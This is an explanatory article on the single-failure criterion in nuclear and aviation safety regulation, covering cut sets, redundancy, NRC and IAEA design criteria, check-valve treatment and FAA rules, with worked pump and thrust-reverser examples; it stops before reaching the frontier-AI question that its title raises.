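# The single-failure criterion in nuclear and aviation regulation, and whether frontier AI could have one

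## What the single-failure rule requires

The single-failure criterion is a design rule that nuclear and aviation regulators apply to safety-critical equipment. It requires that a system still perform its safety function, or avoid catastrophe, after any one failure. To check a design, an engineer assumes that a particular pump, valve, cable or sensor has stopped working, traces the consequences through the system, and then does the same for the next item.

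### A protected function and a forbidden outcome

Each safety system in a reactor must still be able to do its job when any one of its components has failed. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a comparison of national rules for the Canadian regulator, states the rule similarly. In an airliner, no single failure may result in a catastrophic failure condition. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to manufacturers on how to show compliance, defines this as a condition that would cause multiple fatalities (two or more), usually with the loss of the airplane.

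The reactor rule thus protects a safety function, a task needed to prevent or limit serious harm. The Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled rules of US federal agencies, lists examples in its definition of safety equipment: keeping the boundary around the reactor coolant intact, shutting the reactor down and holding it in a safe state, and preventing or mitigating accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. A cooling system that loses its function when one part breaks violates the rule even if other safeguards would have protected everyone outside the plant.

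The airliner rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, but one failure may disable a function entirely if the result is less severe. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity. A single failure may cause a "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload, as long as that condition is remote, occurring on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours or less often. Aircraft engineers therefore have to judge how bad each loss would be before they know whether the ban applies, and if they underestimate the severity, a dangerous failure can be wrongly exempted.

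### Two pumps, one tank and one valve

A simple, hypothetical emergency cooling system shows how the rule works. The system supplies a reactor with extra water after a pipe break. A pipe runs from a water tank through one normally shut valve, then splits to feed two pumps, A and B. The system's safety function is to cool the core, and either pump alone can deliver enough water to do so.

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, whether it stops or does the wrong thing. The valve may stick shut, a pump motor may burn out, or the tank may leak until it is empty. Redundancy means having more than one independent means of performing the same function, as the system does with its pumps. Two items are independent only if the failure of one neither causes the failure of the other nor shares a cause with it. If pump A can burst and flood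 pump B's motor, the pumps are not independent. Both industries count such linked losses as one failure. The FAA's definition of a single failure also includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent, so the applicant must prove independence.

To find the weak points, engineers list the system's cut sets. A cut set is a combination of failures sufficient to cause the accident, here the loss of cooling water. It is minimal if every failure in it is needed, and its order is the number of failures it contains. The two-pump system has three minimal cut sets:

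- the tank, by itself (order one);
- the valve, by itself (order one);
- pump A together with pump B (order two).

If the valve and pump A both failed, the water would also stop, but that combination is not minimal, because the valve's failure alone is enough. Cooling fails if the tank fails, the valve fails, or both pumps fail. The single-failure criterion forbids minimal cut sets of order one. This system has two, the tank and the valve, so it does not comply despite its spare pump.

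Adding more pumps would not help, as a comparison of possible changes makes plain.

| Design | Minimal cut sets | Order one? |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one valve, one tank | tank; valve; both pumps | Yes: tank and valve |
| A third pump added | tank; valve; all three pumps | Yes: tank and valve |
| Two pumps, with a second valve beside the first | tank; both valves; both pumps | Yes: tank |
| Two separate sets, each with its own tank, valve and pump | nine pairs, one item from each set | No |

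The last design has two trains, each a complete set of equipment that can perform a reactor safety function by itself. Any one of three failures disables a train, so there are nine ways to lose both, each requiring two failures. The tank in the third design is harder to judge because it is a passive component, one that need not move or change state to do its job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* leaves open when a designer must assume that a passive component in a fluid system fails. The FAA's guidance does not distinguish between active and passive parts in this way.

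Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describe a procedure that leads to the same weak points. The analyst first specifies the safety function, then identifies the groups of equipment that can perform it and verifies that those groups are independent. If the analyst cannot establish independence, they search systematically for failures. In the example, the search would begin upstream of the pumps, where both draw on the same pipe.

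Shared equipment does not always break the rule. American reactors must have two physically independent circuits from the power grid, yet the Code of Federal Regulations allows both to run through one switchyard, the outdoor station where the lines meet. A single failure there could cut the plant off from the grid. But the plant must also have an on-site supply that can power the vital functions without the grid, even after a single failure in that supply. Whether a shared item breaks the rule depends on how much of the plant the analyst counts as the system.

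Redundancy also differs from defence in depth, which uses several successive safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. Two redundant pumps do the same job. The containment, an essentially leak-tight structure around the reactor, is a separate safeguard that still stands between the radioactive material and the public if no water arrives and the fuel overheats. The American definition tests a system against its own safety functions, so the cooling system has to pass without credit for the containment, and the shared valve remains a problem.

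### A failure assumed, whatever its probability

Engineers call this kind of rule deterministic. In the FAA's words, the failure of any single element "must be assumed, regardless of its probability". A manufacturer therefore cannot rule out a valve failure on the grounds that the valve has never stuck in forty years of service. A probabilistic rule instead limits how often an accident may happen and lets the designer meet that limit with spare equipment, better parts or more frequent tests.

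Invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a regulator allows the cooling system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. For the system with the shared tank and valve, the probability of failure on demand is approximately

P(tank) + P(valve) + P(pump A) × P(pump B),

provided that the failures are independent and rare. If the tank fails once in a million demands, the valve once in 100,000 and each pump once in 1,000, the total is about 12 in a million. The design meets the limit with a wide margin and breaks the single-failure criterion. Now take two complete trains built from poor parts, each of which fails once in 50 demands. Both fail together once in 2,500 demands. That design satisfies the criterion and misses the limit by a factor of four.

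On those figures the system with the shared valve is much safer, which favors the probabilistic rule. The case for the deterministic rule is that the figures may be wrong. Suppose the valve really fails once in 1,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the designer believed. The shared-valve system then also fails about once in 1,000 demands, because a valve failure alone is enough to cause a loss of cooling. If one valve in the two-train system fails an extra once in 1,000 demands, this matters only when the other train is also down, so it adds one system failure in 50,000 demands. Redundancy therefore limits the effect of one bad estimate, as long as the trains are independent. The FAA similarly considers a purely quantitative analysis generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic condition is improbable enough, because such analysis is too variable and uncertain.

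Probability still enters a deterministic rule when regulators decide which failures to consider. In the Federal Register (2003), the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, the NRC acknowledged that the deterministic approach contains "implied elements of probability" and omits a rupture of the reactor vessel as too improbable to include. IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995), an amendment to the engineering society's standard for reactor safety systems, also allows a probabilistic assessment to remove failures that are not credible. According to the NRC's slides, exclusions may be based on reliability analysis or operating experience, but a probabilistic assessment may not replace the single-failure analysis. In aviation, the exceptions are narrow. The FAA will treat a catastrophic condition from one failure as improbable enough only if the failure needs operating or environmental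 conditions that are themselves extremely remote, or if its physics is too implausible for anyone to expect it. A failure that cannot be excluded on grounds like these must be considered, even if its probability is low.

Aviation regulators impose both a single-failure rule and a probability limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, and each such condition must also be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

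American nuclear regulators have begun to offer licensing routes that rely more on probability. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, an additional pathway that bases more of a reactor's design and operation on risk analysis. The law firm Perkins Coie describes it as a departure from the older Parts 50 and 52, which use standard assumptions such as the single failure. In July the NRC issued a wider proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria, which contain the single-failure definition, without requesting a formal exemption. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to take up a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

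The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It described draft guidance that would sort the events that can start an accident by expected frequency. Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would get the traditional conservative analysis. Rarer ones, down to once in a million reactor-years, would get a more realistic analysis, and anything rarer than that would generally need none. The committee supported the rulemaking at a high level and noted that applicants who deviate must still keep adequate defence in depth and safety margins. It also warned that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities.

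### What the rule does not promise

A design can satisfy the single-failure criterion and still fail through two independent faults. In the system with two trains, a stuck valve in one and a burnt-out motor in the other leave the core without water. The criterion also does not set an accident rate. Nine pairs of failures can defeat that system, and compliance does not establish how often any of them will occur. Where a design meets the criterion but there is reason to think it may miss its reliability targets, the IEEE standard calls for a probabilistic assessment. The FAA also tells applicants to consider further failures during the same flight, and relies on the one-in-a-billion limit to keep dangerous combinations rare.

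A single-failure analysis can include several failed components. According to Basic and Vrbanic, a reactor analysis combines the one assumed failure with every failure that follows from it, every identifiable failure that tests would not reveal, and every failure that causes or results from the accident under study.

Maintenance also complicates the count, because while pump A is out for repair, pump B becomes a cut set of order one, meaning that its failure alone would disable the system. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the protection system, which detects trouble and starts the safety equipment, to keep its minimum redundancy when one component is out of service, unless the applicant can demonstrate acceptable reliability in another way.

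Every application of the rule turns on four questions, and the two-pump system could pass or fail on any of them.

The FAA separates failures from errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design, construction, operation or maintenance. An error may cause a failure but is not one itself. For example, if a designer specifies too small a valve and it opens as specified, the reactor core gets too little water even though no component has failed.

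A fire that destroys both pumps counts as a single failure under either rule, but only if someone has noticed that the pumps share a room.

What the rule requires depends on which function or outcome it protects. An engineer who defines the function as "pumping" and draws the system boundary around the two pumps will find no cut set of order one, because the analysis leaves out the tank and the valve. The international standard that Basic and Vrbanic review gives less room for this because it applies the criterion to each "safety group", meaning all the equipment that must act in response to a given starting event.

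In aviation, the applicant identifies the failure conditions, assesses their severity and chooses how to show compliance. The FAA then decides whether the evidence supports a finding of compliance.

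## How the rule is applied to a nuclear reactor

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed the country's reactors, began drafting general criteria for their design in the 1960s. It published the finished criteria on February 20, 1971, as *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Part 50 contains the federal rules for licensing reactors, and the NRC inherited it when it became the regulator in 1975.

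### The definition and the systems it covers

Appendix A defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. A fluid or electric system passes if it can still perform its safety functions after any one component fails, whether active or passive, assuming the components of the other type work. An engineer therefore does not have to assume both a stuck valve and a cracked pipe unless one causes the other.

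The definition takes effect through the individual criteria that invoke it.

| Criterion | System | What the system must still do after a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | On-site electric power, including batteries | Power the equipment that cools the core and keeps the containment intact |
| 21 | Protection system | Detect trouble and start the safety equipment |
| 34 | Residual heat removal | Carry away the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown |
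| 35 | Emergency core cooling | Cool the core after a loss of coolant |
| 38 | Containment heat removal | Reduce pressure and temperature in the containment quickly and keep them low |
| 41 | Containment atmosphere cleanup | Limit radioactive releases and control hydrogen and oxygen |
| 44 | Cooling water | Carry heat from safety equipment to an ultimate heat sink, such as a river or the sea |

The five fluid-system criteria, 34 to 44, have almost the same wording. Each system must be able to work with either source of power alone, the plant's own supply and the grid, even if a single failure occurs. Each must also have ways to detect a leak and isolate the leaking section so that the rest can keep running.

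A few criteria prescribe hardware instead. A pipe that passes through the containment wall and connects to the reactor coolant or to the air inside normally needs two isolation valves, one on each side of the wall. If one valve fails to close, the other can still seal the pipe. A closed pipe that connects to neither needs only one valve, outside the wall, because the pipe itself is also a barrier.

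Regulators have amended the appendix seven times, most recently in 2007, yet its introduction still describes the criteria as incomplete. A footnote still lists the treatment of passive failures in fluid systems as "under development", as it did in 1971. The introduction also lists the minimum redundancy of fluid systems as undefined. An applicant must still address both, because an omission from the criteria does not excuse a plant from meeting the necessary safety requirements.

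### The guidance that filled the gaps

For electrical equipment, American regulators relied on an engineering standard. In June 1973 they issued Regulatory Guide 1.53, which describes acceptable ways to meet the criterion in the power, instrumentation and control parts of safety systems. According to the NRC, the guide conditionally endorsed IEEE 379, then a year-old trial-use standard. IEEE clarified the analysis procedure in new editions in 1977, 1988, 1994 and 2000, but the NRC did not prepare an update to the guide until 2003. A later edition, IEEE (2014), has the same electrical scope and includes an annex with examples of failures that tests do not detect.

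Pumps, pipes and valves fall outside that standard. The NRC's staff explained its practice for them in SECY-77-439, a 1977 paper to the agency's commissioners. The commissioners had asked how the paper was progressing, according to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1977), a memo recording the follow-up to a June briefing on battery power at reactors.

*Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132*, by the NRC official Crutchfield (1995), contains the fullest later account of the paper. In applying the criterion, the staff generally assumed failures only in systems and components that it judged to have a credible chance of failing.

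### A large pipe break, step by step

The standard accident for testing emergency cooling is a loss of coolant. According to an NRC staff paper on reactors that fail to shut down, the plant must cope with a range of pipe breaks, the loss of either on-site or off-site power, and a single active failure.

An illustrative pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its coolant under enough pressure to prevent boiling, has two trains, A and B. Each has a diesel generator, a battery and four pumps: one injects water at high pressure, one injects it at low pressure, one sprays the containment and one circulates cooling water. Either train can do the whole job alone. The plant also has accumulators, tanks of pressurized water that empty into the reactor without pumps once the reactor's pressure drops.

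The analysis starts with a pipe break. Appendix A sets the upper limit at a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system, meaning the pipe snaps and water pours out of both ends. The reactor loses water and pressure. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat.

The engineer next works out what the break damages. A snapped pipe can whip into nearby equipment, and the escaping jet can damage it too. If the pipe cut train B's injection line, that loss would be part of the accident, and the engineer would still have to assume a single failure on top of it. Train A would then have no backup. Designers therefore use barriers, restraints and distance to protect both trains from the break. Appendix A allows them to leave out these mechanical effects if an NRC-approved analysis shows that the pipe is extremely unlikely to rupture.

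If the grid connection fails, every pump stops and the plant depends on its two diesel generators. The engineer then assumes one further failure at a time and compares the results.

| Assumed failure in train A | What train A loses | What train A can still do |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pump does not start | High-pressure injection | Inject at low pressure, spray the containment, circulate cooling water |
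| Shared injection valve closes by itself | Both routes into the reactor | Spray the containment, circulate cooling water |
| Cooling-water pump stops | Heat removal, and cooling for the other pumps | Run the other pumps until they overheat |
| Diesel generator does not start | All four pumps | Nothing that needs a pump |

Losing the diesel generator is the worst failure in the table because it stops all four pumps that the generator powers. The four stopped pumps still count as one failure because they share one cause. The plant is left with the accumulators and train B, which has one pump of each kind and diesel generator B to run them.

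The engineer also has to calculate whether the surviving pumps deliver enough water soon enough. Criterion 35 requires the system to prevent fuel damage that could interfere with continued cooling, and to keep the reaction between the fuel's hot metal cladding and the surrounding steam or water negligible. Train B must also lower the pressure in the containment and carry the heat out of the building. If its pumps could supply only half the water the core needs, the plant would fail the test despite having a working train.

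The search should also include equipment that supports the diesel. Suppose battery A supplies the current that starts diesel generator A and operates its switches. If the battery fails, the plant loses the same four pumps and some of train A's instruments and controls. A table listing only pumps and diesels would omit this failure.

The timing of the failure adds more cases. At the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 505th Meeting* (2003), Satish Aggarwal, who wrote the revised Regulatory Guide 1.53, told the committee that the failure could occur before the accident or at any time during it. A diesel generator that starts correctly but breaks down an hour later is therefore a separate case from one that never starts.

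After the initial injection, the storage tank runs low and the pumps begin to draw water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. Valves have to change position for this, and any one of them could be the single failure. The system may then have to run for a long time, so the staff also considers a passive failure, such as a leaking pump seal. Operators would isolate the leaking train and continue with the other. Both diesel generators are assumed to work in this case, because the definition covers active and passive failures separately.

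The engineer then repeats the analysis with the grid available and the plant's own supply lost, and again for smaller breaks. A small break can leave the reactor at a pressure too high for the low-pressure pumps to inject water. The result may then depend on the high-pressure pumps, which matter little in the largest break.

Which failure is worst depends on what the engineer is calculating. Basic and Vrbanic, reviewing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), note that a cautious assumption for one system can be incautious for another. For instance, assuming that a spray pump fails is cautious when calculating the highest pressure in the containment. It can be incautious when calculating core cooling, because a working spray lowers the containment pressure, which can slow the refilling of the core. According to the same guidance, excessive caution can also impose demands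 on components that make them less reliable.

### Which system has to survive

The two-train reactor has a spare for every pump, but some plants meet the rule without duplicating every system. At the 2003 meeting, committee member Graham Leitch described a boiling-water reactor with one high-pressure injection system and no direct replacement for it. If that system fails, operators release steam to lower the reactor's pressure and then inject water with low-pressure pumps.

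Another member, George Apostolakis, pointed out that such a plant has only one way to inject water at high pressure. The high-pressure system alone fails the criterion, but the plant passes if the criterion is applied to the function of keeping the core cool, because it has two different ways of doing that. Aggarwal accepted the second reading and told the committee that the criterion applied to both systems and functions.

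Graham Wallis, the committee's vice chairman, objected that "a system is a meaningless word" because it covers whatever the speaker wants. Apostolakis had moved the discussion to functions for that reason, but Wallis replied that someone must still decide how to divide the functions. Both "keeping the core cool" and "injecting water at high pressure" are functions. Apostolakis said that in practice analysts fail individual trains until they find the most limiting case, then assume that failure.

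That procedure makes the criterion workable, though drawing the boundary still takes judgment. Defining the function broadly lets the applicant take credit for different kinds of equipment, which may be harder for a shared fault to disable. But it also adds steps. In Leitch's example, the steam-release valves have to open, and the reactor has to lose pressure quickly enough for the low-pressure pumps to help. Those valves need their own single-failure analysis.

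### Active failures, passive failures and the check valve

Crutchfield reports from SECY-77-439 that an active failure in a fluid system occurs when a component does not move when it should, or moves when it should not. For example, a pump may fail to start, or a motor-driven valve may stick. Operator error can also cause active failures. A passive failure is a breach in the piping, such as a leaking seal, or a mechanical fault that obstructs the flow, such as a blocked line. Electrical systems have no such division, so the designer must assume the failure of a cable just as they would that of a switch.

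A valve that starts in the right position can still be the assumed single failure, because it might move when it should not (spurious actuation). In the pipe-break example, the injection valve only had to stay open, but it closed on its own and cut off two pumps. One remedy is to lock out power to the valve's motor, and the staff then allows the designer to treat the valve as passive. However, operators cannot move the valve remotely until someone restores the power.

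The label matters because the staff treats passive failures more leniently. In 1977 it judged, from licensing experience since 1969, that most passive failures in fluid systems were too improbable to assume in addition to the accident. Some passive failures, including pipe breaks, still count as the start of an accident. A second passive failure is considered only in the long-term phase, when the pumps recirculate water. The staff's review manual requires this for the emergency cooling system but, according to Crutchfield, does not define a passive failure.

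This division works poorly for check valves. A check valve lets water flow only one way, and the pressure of the water opens or closes it. It has no motor, which suggests a passive component, but it has to move to do its job. SECY-77-439 classed its failure to move as passive, while a standard from the American Nuclear Society classed it as active.

The failure rates support the stricter view. An IAEA paper that Crutchfield cites found that check valves tested about once a year have a probability of failure closer to that of active components (3 to 30 failures per million hours) than to that of passive ones (1 to 10 failures per billion hours). Over a full year, the active range gives about a 3 to 23 percent chance of failure, while the top of the passive range gives a chance below one in 10,000. The paper recommended assuming a check-valve failure, to be cautious.

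The question became pressing in the 1990s, when manufacturers proposed reactors, such as Westinghouse's AP600, whose safety systems used gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps for cooling. Pump pressure in an older plant can force open a sticking check valve, but the driving force in the new designs was so weak that it might not.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which represented the utilities' requirements for these reactors, argued that well-designed check valves would be reliable enough that designers need not assume they would fail. This was inconsistent with its endorsement of the standard that classed them as active. The NRC's staff proposed to treat check valves in the new safety systems as active unless the designer could document a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per year or less. The commissioners approved the proposal. Its threshold is close to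 the top of the IAEA paper's passive range. For existing plants, the staff kept its older practice of treating most check valves as passive.

The same kind of valve could therefore be exempt in one plant but have to be treated as a single failure in another. The difference had a physical basis, because the newer valves worked under lower pressure. But Crutchfield acknowledged that operating experience suggested check valves might be less reliable than engineers had first expected, which is a concern for older plants too.

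For the gravity-driven designs, the NRC also had to decide what counts as success. Its guidance under Criterion 34 had called for reaching cold shutdown, about 93°C for a pressurized-water reactor, within 36 hours using only safety-grade equipment. The new passive systems could not cool the reactor below the boiling point of water. The staff therefore accepted 215.6°C as a safe, stable condition after events other than a loss of coolant, provided the design demonstrated acceptable performance. The systems still had to reach that condition after a single failure. They had enough water for 72 hours, after which the plant would need other equipment to refill the pool.

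### The international rule and the number of trains

Requirement 25 of the IAEA's design standard, SSR-2/1, states the criterion. Basic and Vrbanic quote the 2015 text, which the agency was then revising after the Fukushima accident. That text applies the criterion to safety groups and requires designers to count spurious action as a type of failure.

Leitch's boiling-water reactor is easier to judge under this wording, because a safety group includes everything that responds to a particular accident. However, Basic and Vrbanic found that SSR-2/1 used the term only in Requirement 25 and did not define it there, so they had to take the meaning from the IAEA's separate glossary.

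The IAEA's rule is stricter than American practice on passive components. It requires designers to account for a passive failure unless an analysis of their particular plant shows, with a high level of confidence, that the failure is very unlikely and that the initiating accident would not affect the component's function. The NRC's staff, based on its licensing experience, initially presumed that designers did not need to account for passive failures in most fluid systems.

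National regulators differ on such details. According to the IAEA paper that Crutchfield describes, some countries did not require designers to assume that a simple check valve would fail to open. Others treated a check valve as active if it had to change position during the accident.

National rules differ more in how they treat maintenance. The American criteria for cooling systems require the function to survive a single failure, but they don't assume that another train is already out for repair. Finland requires some vital functions to survive one failure while another train is under maintenance. Engineers call this N+2 because a function that needs N trains must have two more.

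If a plant has n trains installed and m of them are under maintenance, n − 1 − m remain after a single failure, and together they must supply all the cooling the plant needs.

| Trains installed | After one failure | After one failure with another train under maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Two | One remains and must supply 100% | None remains |
| Three | Two remain and must supply 50% each | One remains and must supply 100% |
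| Four | Three remain and must supply about 33% each | Two remain and must supply 50% each |

When one train is enough to perform a safety function, a plant with two trains can meet the ordinary criterion but not the Finnish requirement. A plant with three full-capacity trains can meet both. With four trains, each needs only half the full capacity. The extra trains also let an operator repair one while the reactor runs and still withstand a failure elsewhere.

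The break itself may make another train ineffective. If each train injects into its own section of reactor piping, water sent to the broken section may spill out before it reaches the core. A four-train plant would then have one train spilling, one failed and one under repair, so the fourth would have to supply all the water the core needs. A three-train plant arranged this way would have none available. Designers can avoid part of the loss by connecting each train to several sections of piping, but these connections need their own analysis because a fault in a shared pipe could affect more than one train.

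These counts assume that no fire, flood or other shared cause disables more than one train.

### How regulators enforce the rule

Review begins with the license application, which must state the plant's principal design criteria. Appendix A sets the minimum criteria for conventional water-cooled reactors and offers guidance for other types. Some plants may not need every criterion, but the applicant must identify and justify each departure.

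The analysis also has to match the plant the company builds. When the NRC issues a combined license, which covers construction and operation, it must include in the license the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria needed to provide reasonable assurance that the builder has followed it. If the owner later wants to modify the plant, federal rules determine whether the change needs the NRC's prior approval, according to Power Magazine.

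New guidance does not automatically apply to old plants. At the 2003 meeting, the staff said that operating plants would use its update of Regulatory Guide 1.53 voluntarily, when their owners proposed modifications. Two reactors may therefore satisfy the same criterion through analyses based on different editions of the standard.

Testing checks whether the plant still has the redundancy in its design. Appendix A requires designs that let operators test emergency cooling under conditions as close to the real ones as practical, including the switch from normal to emergency power. In the two-train example, such a test would start diesel generator A, connect its pumps and show whether the train responds as the accident analysis assumes. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants can watch these tests and examine the records. A fault that the tests cannot reveal may remain while the operator believes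 both trains work.

A time limit applies when a test finds a fault or a train needs repair. IAEA guidance, as Basic and Vrbanic summarize it, calls for operating limits that specify how much safety equipment must be available, what operators must do if it is not, and how quickly. Operators may have to reduce power or shut down. The permitted time should reflect the remaining redundancy, the reliability of the equipment and the added risk. Operators may not intentionally exceed the limits, and running outside them requires formal instructions and arrangements for approval.

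The technical specifications in American licenses set similar limits. An operator typically has 72 hours to restore one emergency-cooling train or one diesel generator before it must begin shutting down the reactor. If a two-train plant has one train out for three days a year, it lacks a backup for less than 1 percent of the year. American regulators accept that short period without a backup, while the Finnish rule requires enough equipment to avoid it for the functions it covers.

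Applying the rule depends on reviewers who can tell whether an analysis has chosen the right system boundary and the worst failure. A new NRC rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactor demonstrations by the US energy and defense departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that the agency said it would still review each application independently and that existing requirements would remain in force. The article also reported that the agency was losing more staff than normal. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told a congressional hearing that the people leaving were among the most experienced.

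Part 50 also requires operators to report certain events to the NRC. These include conditions that could have prevented a system from performing a safety function, and cases where a single cause disabled two independent trains of the same system. A case of the second kind is evidence that the trains were less independent than the license analysis had assumed.

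## How the rule is applied to an airliner

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to all equipment and systems installed on an American airliner, apart from a short list of exclusions. Paragraph (b)(1) contains the single-failure criterion. The criterion's current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that was published in August and took effect a month later.

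### Two conditions on every catastrophe

Under paragraph (b)(1), any catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A design in which one failure would bring down the airplane therefore does not comply, even if it meets the probability limit.

The ban does not cover hazardous conditions, which rank between major and catastrophic and can seriously injure or kill a small number of people. These conditions must occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours.

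The ban was missing from the general rule from 1970 to 2024. According to the FAA, the omission was inadvertent. The regulations made the ban explicit for flight controls in 1970 and for engine installations in 1977. Manufacturers continued to observe it for other systems too, and a 1988 advisory circular supported the practice, stating that, in general, a condition resulting from a single failure mode could not count as extremely improbable. Advisory circulars do not bind applicants, but the 2024 amendment made the practice law. Because manufacturers already complied, the FAA expected no additional cost.

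The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own standard for large airplanes, CS-25. EASA adopted the recommendations behind the American amendment in 2003, two decades before the FAA did. The FAA describes the European ban on single failures as equivalent to its own.

The two authorities differ more on a companion rule, section 25.302, which covers systems that affect the loads on an airplane's structure, such as an autopilot. The European version covers failure conditions that the applicant has not shown to be extremely improbable, and it does not mention single failures. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that the rule should cover single failures regardless of probability. The FAA kept them in, partly because it has long held that no single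 failure can qualify as extremely improbable, and partly because it concluded that excluding them would reduce safety. A manufacturer that wants approval from both authorities has to satisfy both versions or obtain an exemption or equivalent finding.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The number used for "extremely improbable" dates back to Concorde. According to a history in the FAA's current circular, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that about a tenth of these resulted from the design of the airplane's systems, which gave a target of one per ten million flight hours for all severe accidents with that cause.

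Checking that total would have meant analyzing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators considered onerous. In the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which took over the Concorde standard, they assumed instead that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. They then gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the value since. Two of the three inputs are round guesses. The limit applies to each condition separately, so the total risk depends on how many conditions an airplane has. An imaginary fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in all. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is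 that nobody expects the condition to occur during the operational life of all airplanes of the type. But 100 conditions, all at the limit, would produce about nine accidents.

The FAA justifies keeping the figure by citing the service record of airplanes whose designers combined numerical limits with fail-safe design. It does not present the figure as a goal for the accident rate.

Meeting the numerical limit has never been enough to make a catastrophic single failure acceptable. The original Concorde standard set numerical limits for the less severe categories but none for an individual catastrophic condition, because no foreseeable single failure was allowed to cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. British regulators later added that limit, but only for conditions they considered "statistically controllable", and the FAA notes that it did not apply to single failures with a catastrophic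 outcome. Even for combinations of failures, meeting the limit is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Keeping single failures out of the calculation also avoids an impractical amount of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that one part fails no more than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would have to run such parts for a total of about three billion hours without a failure. Two independent parts that must both fail during the same one-hour flight can each fail about once in 32,000 hours and still meet the limit. A test program or a few years of airline service could provide the roughly 95,000 failure-free hours per part that would support that claim. This reduction in testing depends on the two parts failing independently, which separate tests of each part cannot establish.

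### Fail-safe design

The FAA's general approach, called the fail-safe design concept, starts by assuming a single failure. The circular lists eleven design principles for coping with failures. Some make failures rarer, such as high-quality parts and limits on how long a part may stay in service. Redundancy keeps a function going after a failure, and isolation stops one failure from causing another. Warnings, crew procedures and parts that mechanics can easily check help people find a failure and respond to it. Other principles limit the damage, for example by controlling the path a failure takes or adding a safety margin for conditions nobody foresaw.

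The FAA advises that a design usually needs at least two fail-safe principles. For example, a second hydraulic pump is little help if the crew cannot tell when only one is working.

For designs with many complex or integrated systems, the FAA says the applicant will probably need to write a plan for the analysis, and it recommends agreeing on the methods early.

### An unwanted thrust reverser, step by step

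A thrust reverser redirects part of a jet engine's thrust forward to slow the airplane after landing. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the airplane crashed, killing 223 people. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the 2024 rule, describes the cause as a combination of two failures, a contaminated control valve that was undetected at takeoff and a later short circuit.

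Section 25.933 formerly required a manufacturer to show that the airplane would stay controllable if a thrust reverser deployed in flight. In practice, the FAA also certified many designs on evidence that such a deployment was sufficiently unlikely. The 2024 rule makes this second approach an official alternative. An applicant who chooses it must assume that a deployment would prevent the airplane from flying and landing safely. That makes deployment a catastrophic failure condition, so the applicant must meet both the single-failure ban and the probability limit.

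The analysis below uses a simplified reverser with invented numbers. Hydraulic pressure opens the reverser's doors, and three barriers keep them shut in flight:

- an isolation valve keeps pressure out of the system;
- a selector valve directs any pressure toward closing the doors;
- a mechanical lock holds the doors in place.

After landing, the pilot pulls a lever that sends an electrical command to each barrier. In flight, the doors open only if all three barriers fail.

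Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, early in the design. They list the system's functions and consider what would happen if each one failed or operated at the wrong time. If the thrust reverser does not work after landing, the airplane may need more runway. If it deploys in flight, the applicant has to assume the loss of the airplane. If a reverser is unlocked and the warning does not work, the crew may not know about the danger. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as its own failure condition and expects the applicant to grade it as major unless there is evidence for another grade. Engineers also consider the reverser together with other systems, because losing two functions may be catastrophic even if losing either one is tolerable. They assign the grades using engineering judgment, supported by tests or simulation where the effects are complex.

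Engineers next carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which works upward from the components. They list the ways each component could fail and trace the effect of each failure on the system and the airplane.

| Component | Failure | Effect by itself | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation valve | Opens in flight after a short circuit | Pressure enters, but the doors stay shut | A pressure warning |
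| Selector valve | Contamination moves it to the position that opens the doors | None while the isolation valve keeps pressure out | Nothing |
| Lock | Breaks | None, because no pressure is pushing the doors open | A position sensor |

None of these failures alone opens the doors. The selector valve still needs attention because its failure is latent and could persist for many flights. The 2024 rule limits this kind of risk separately.

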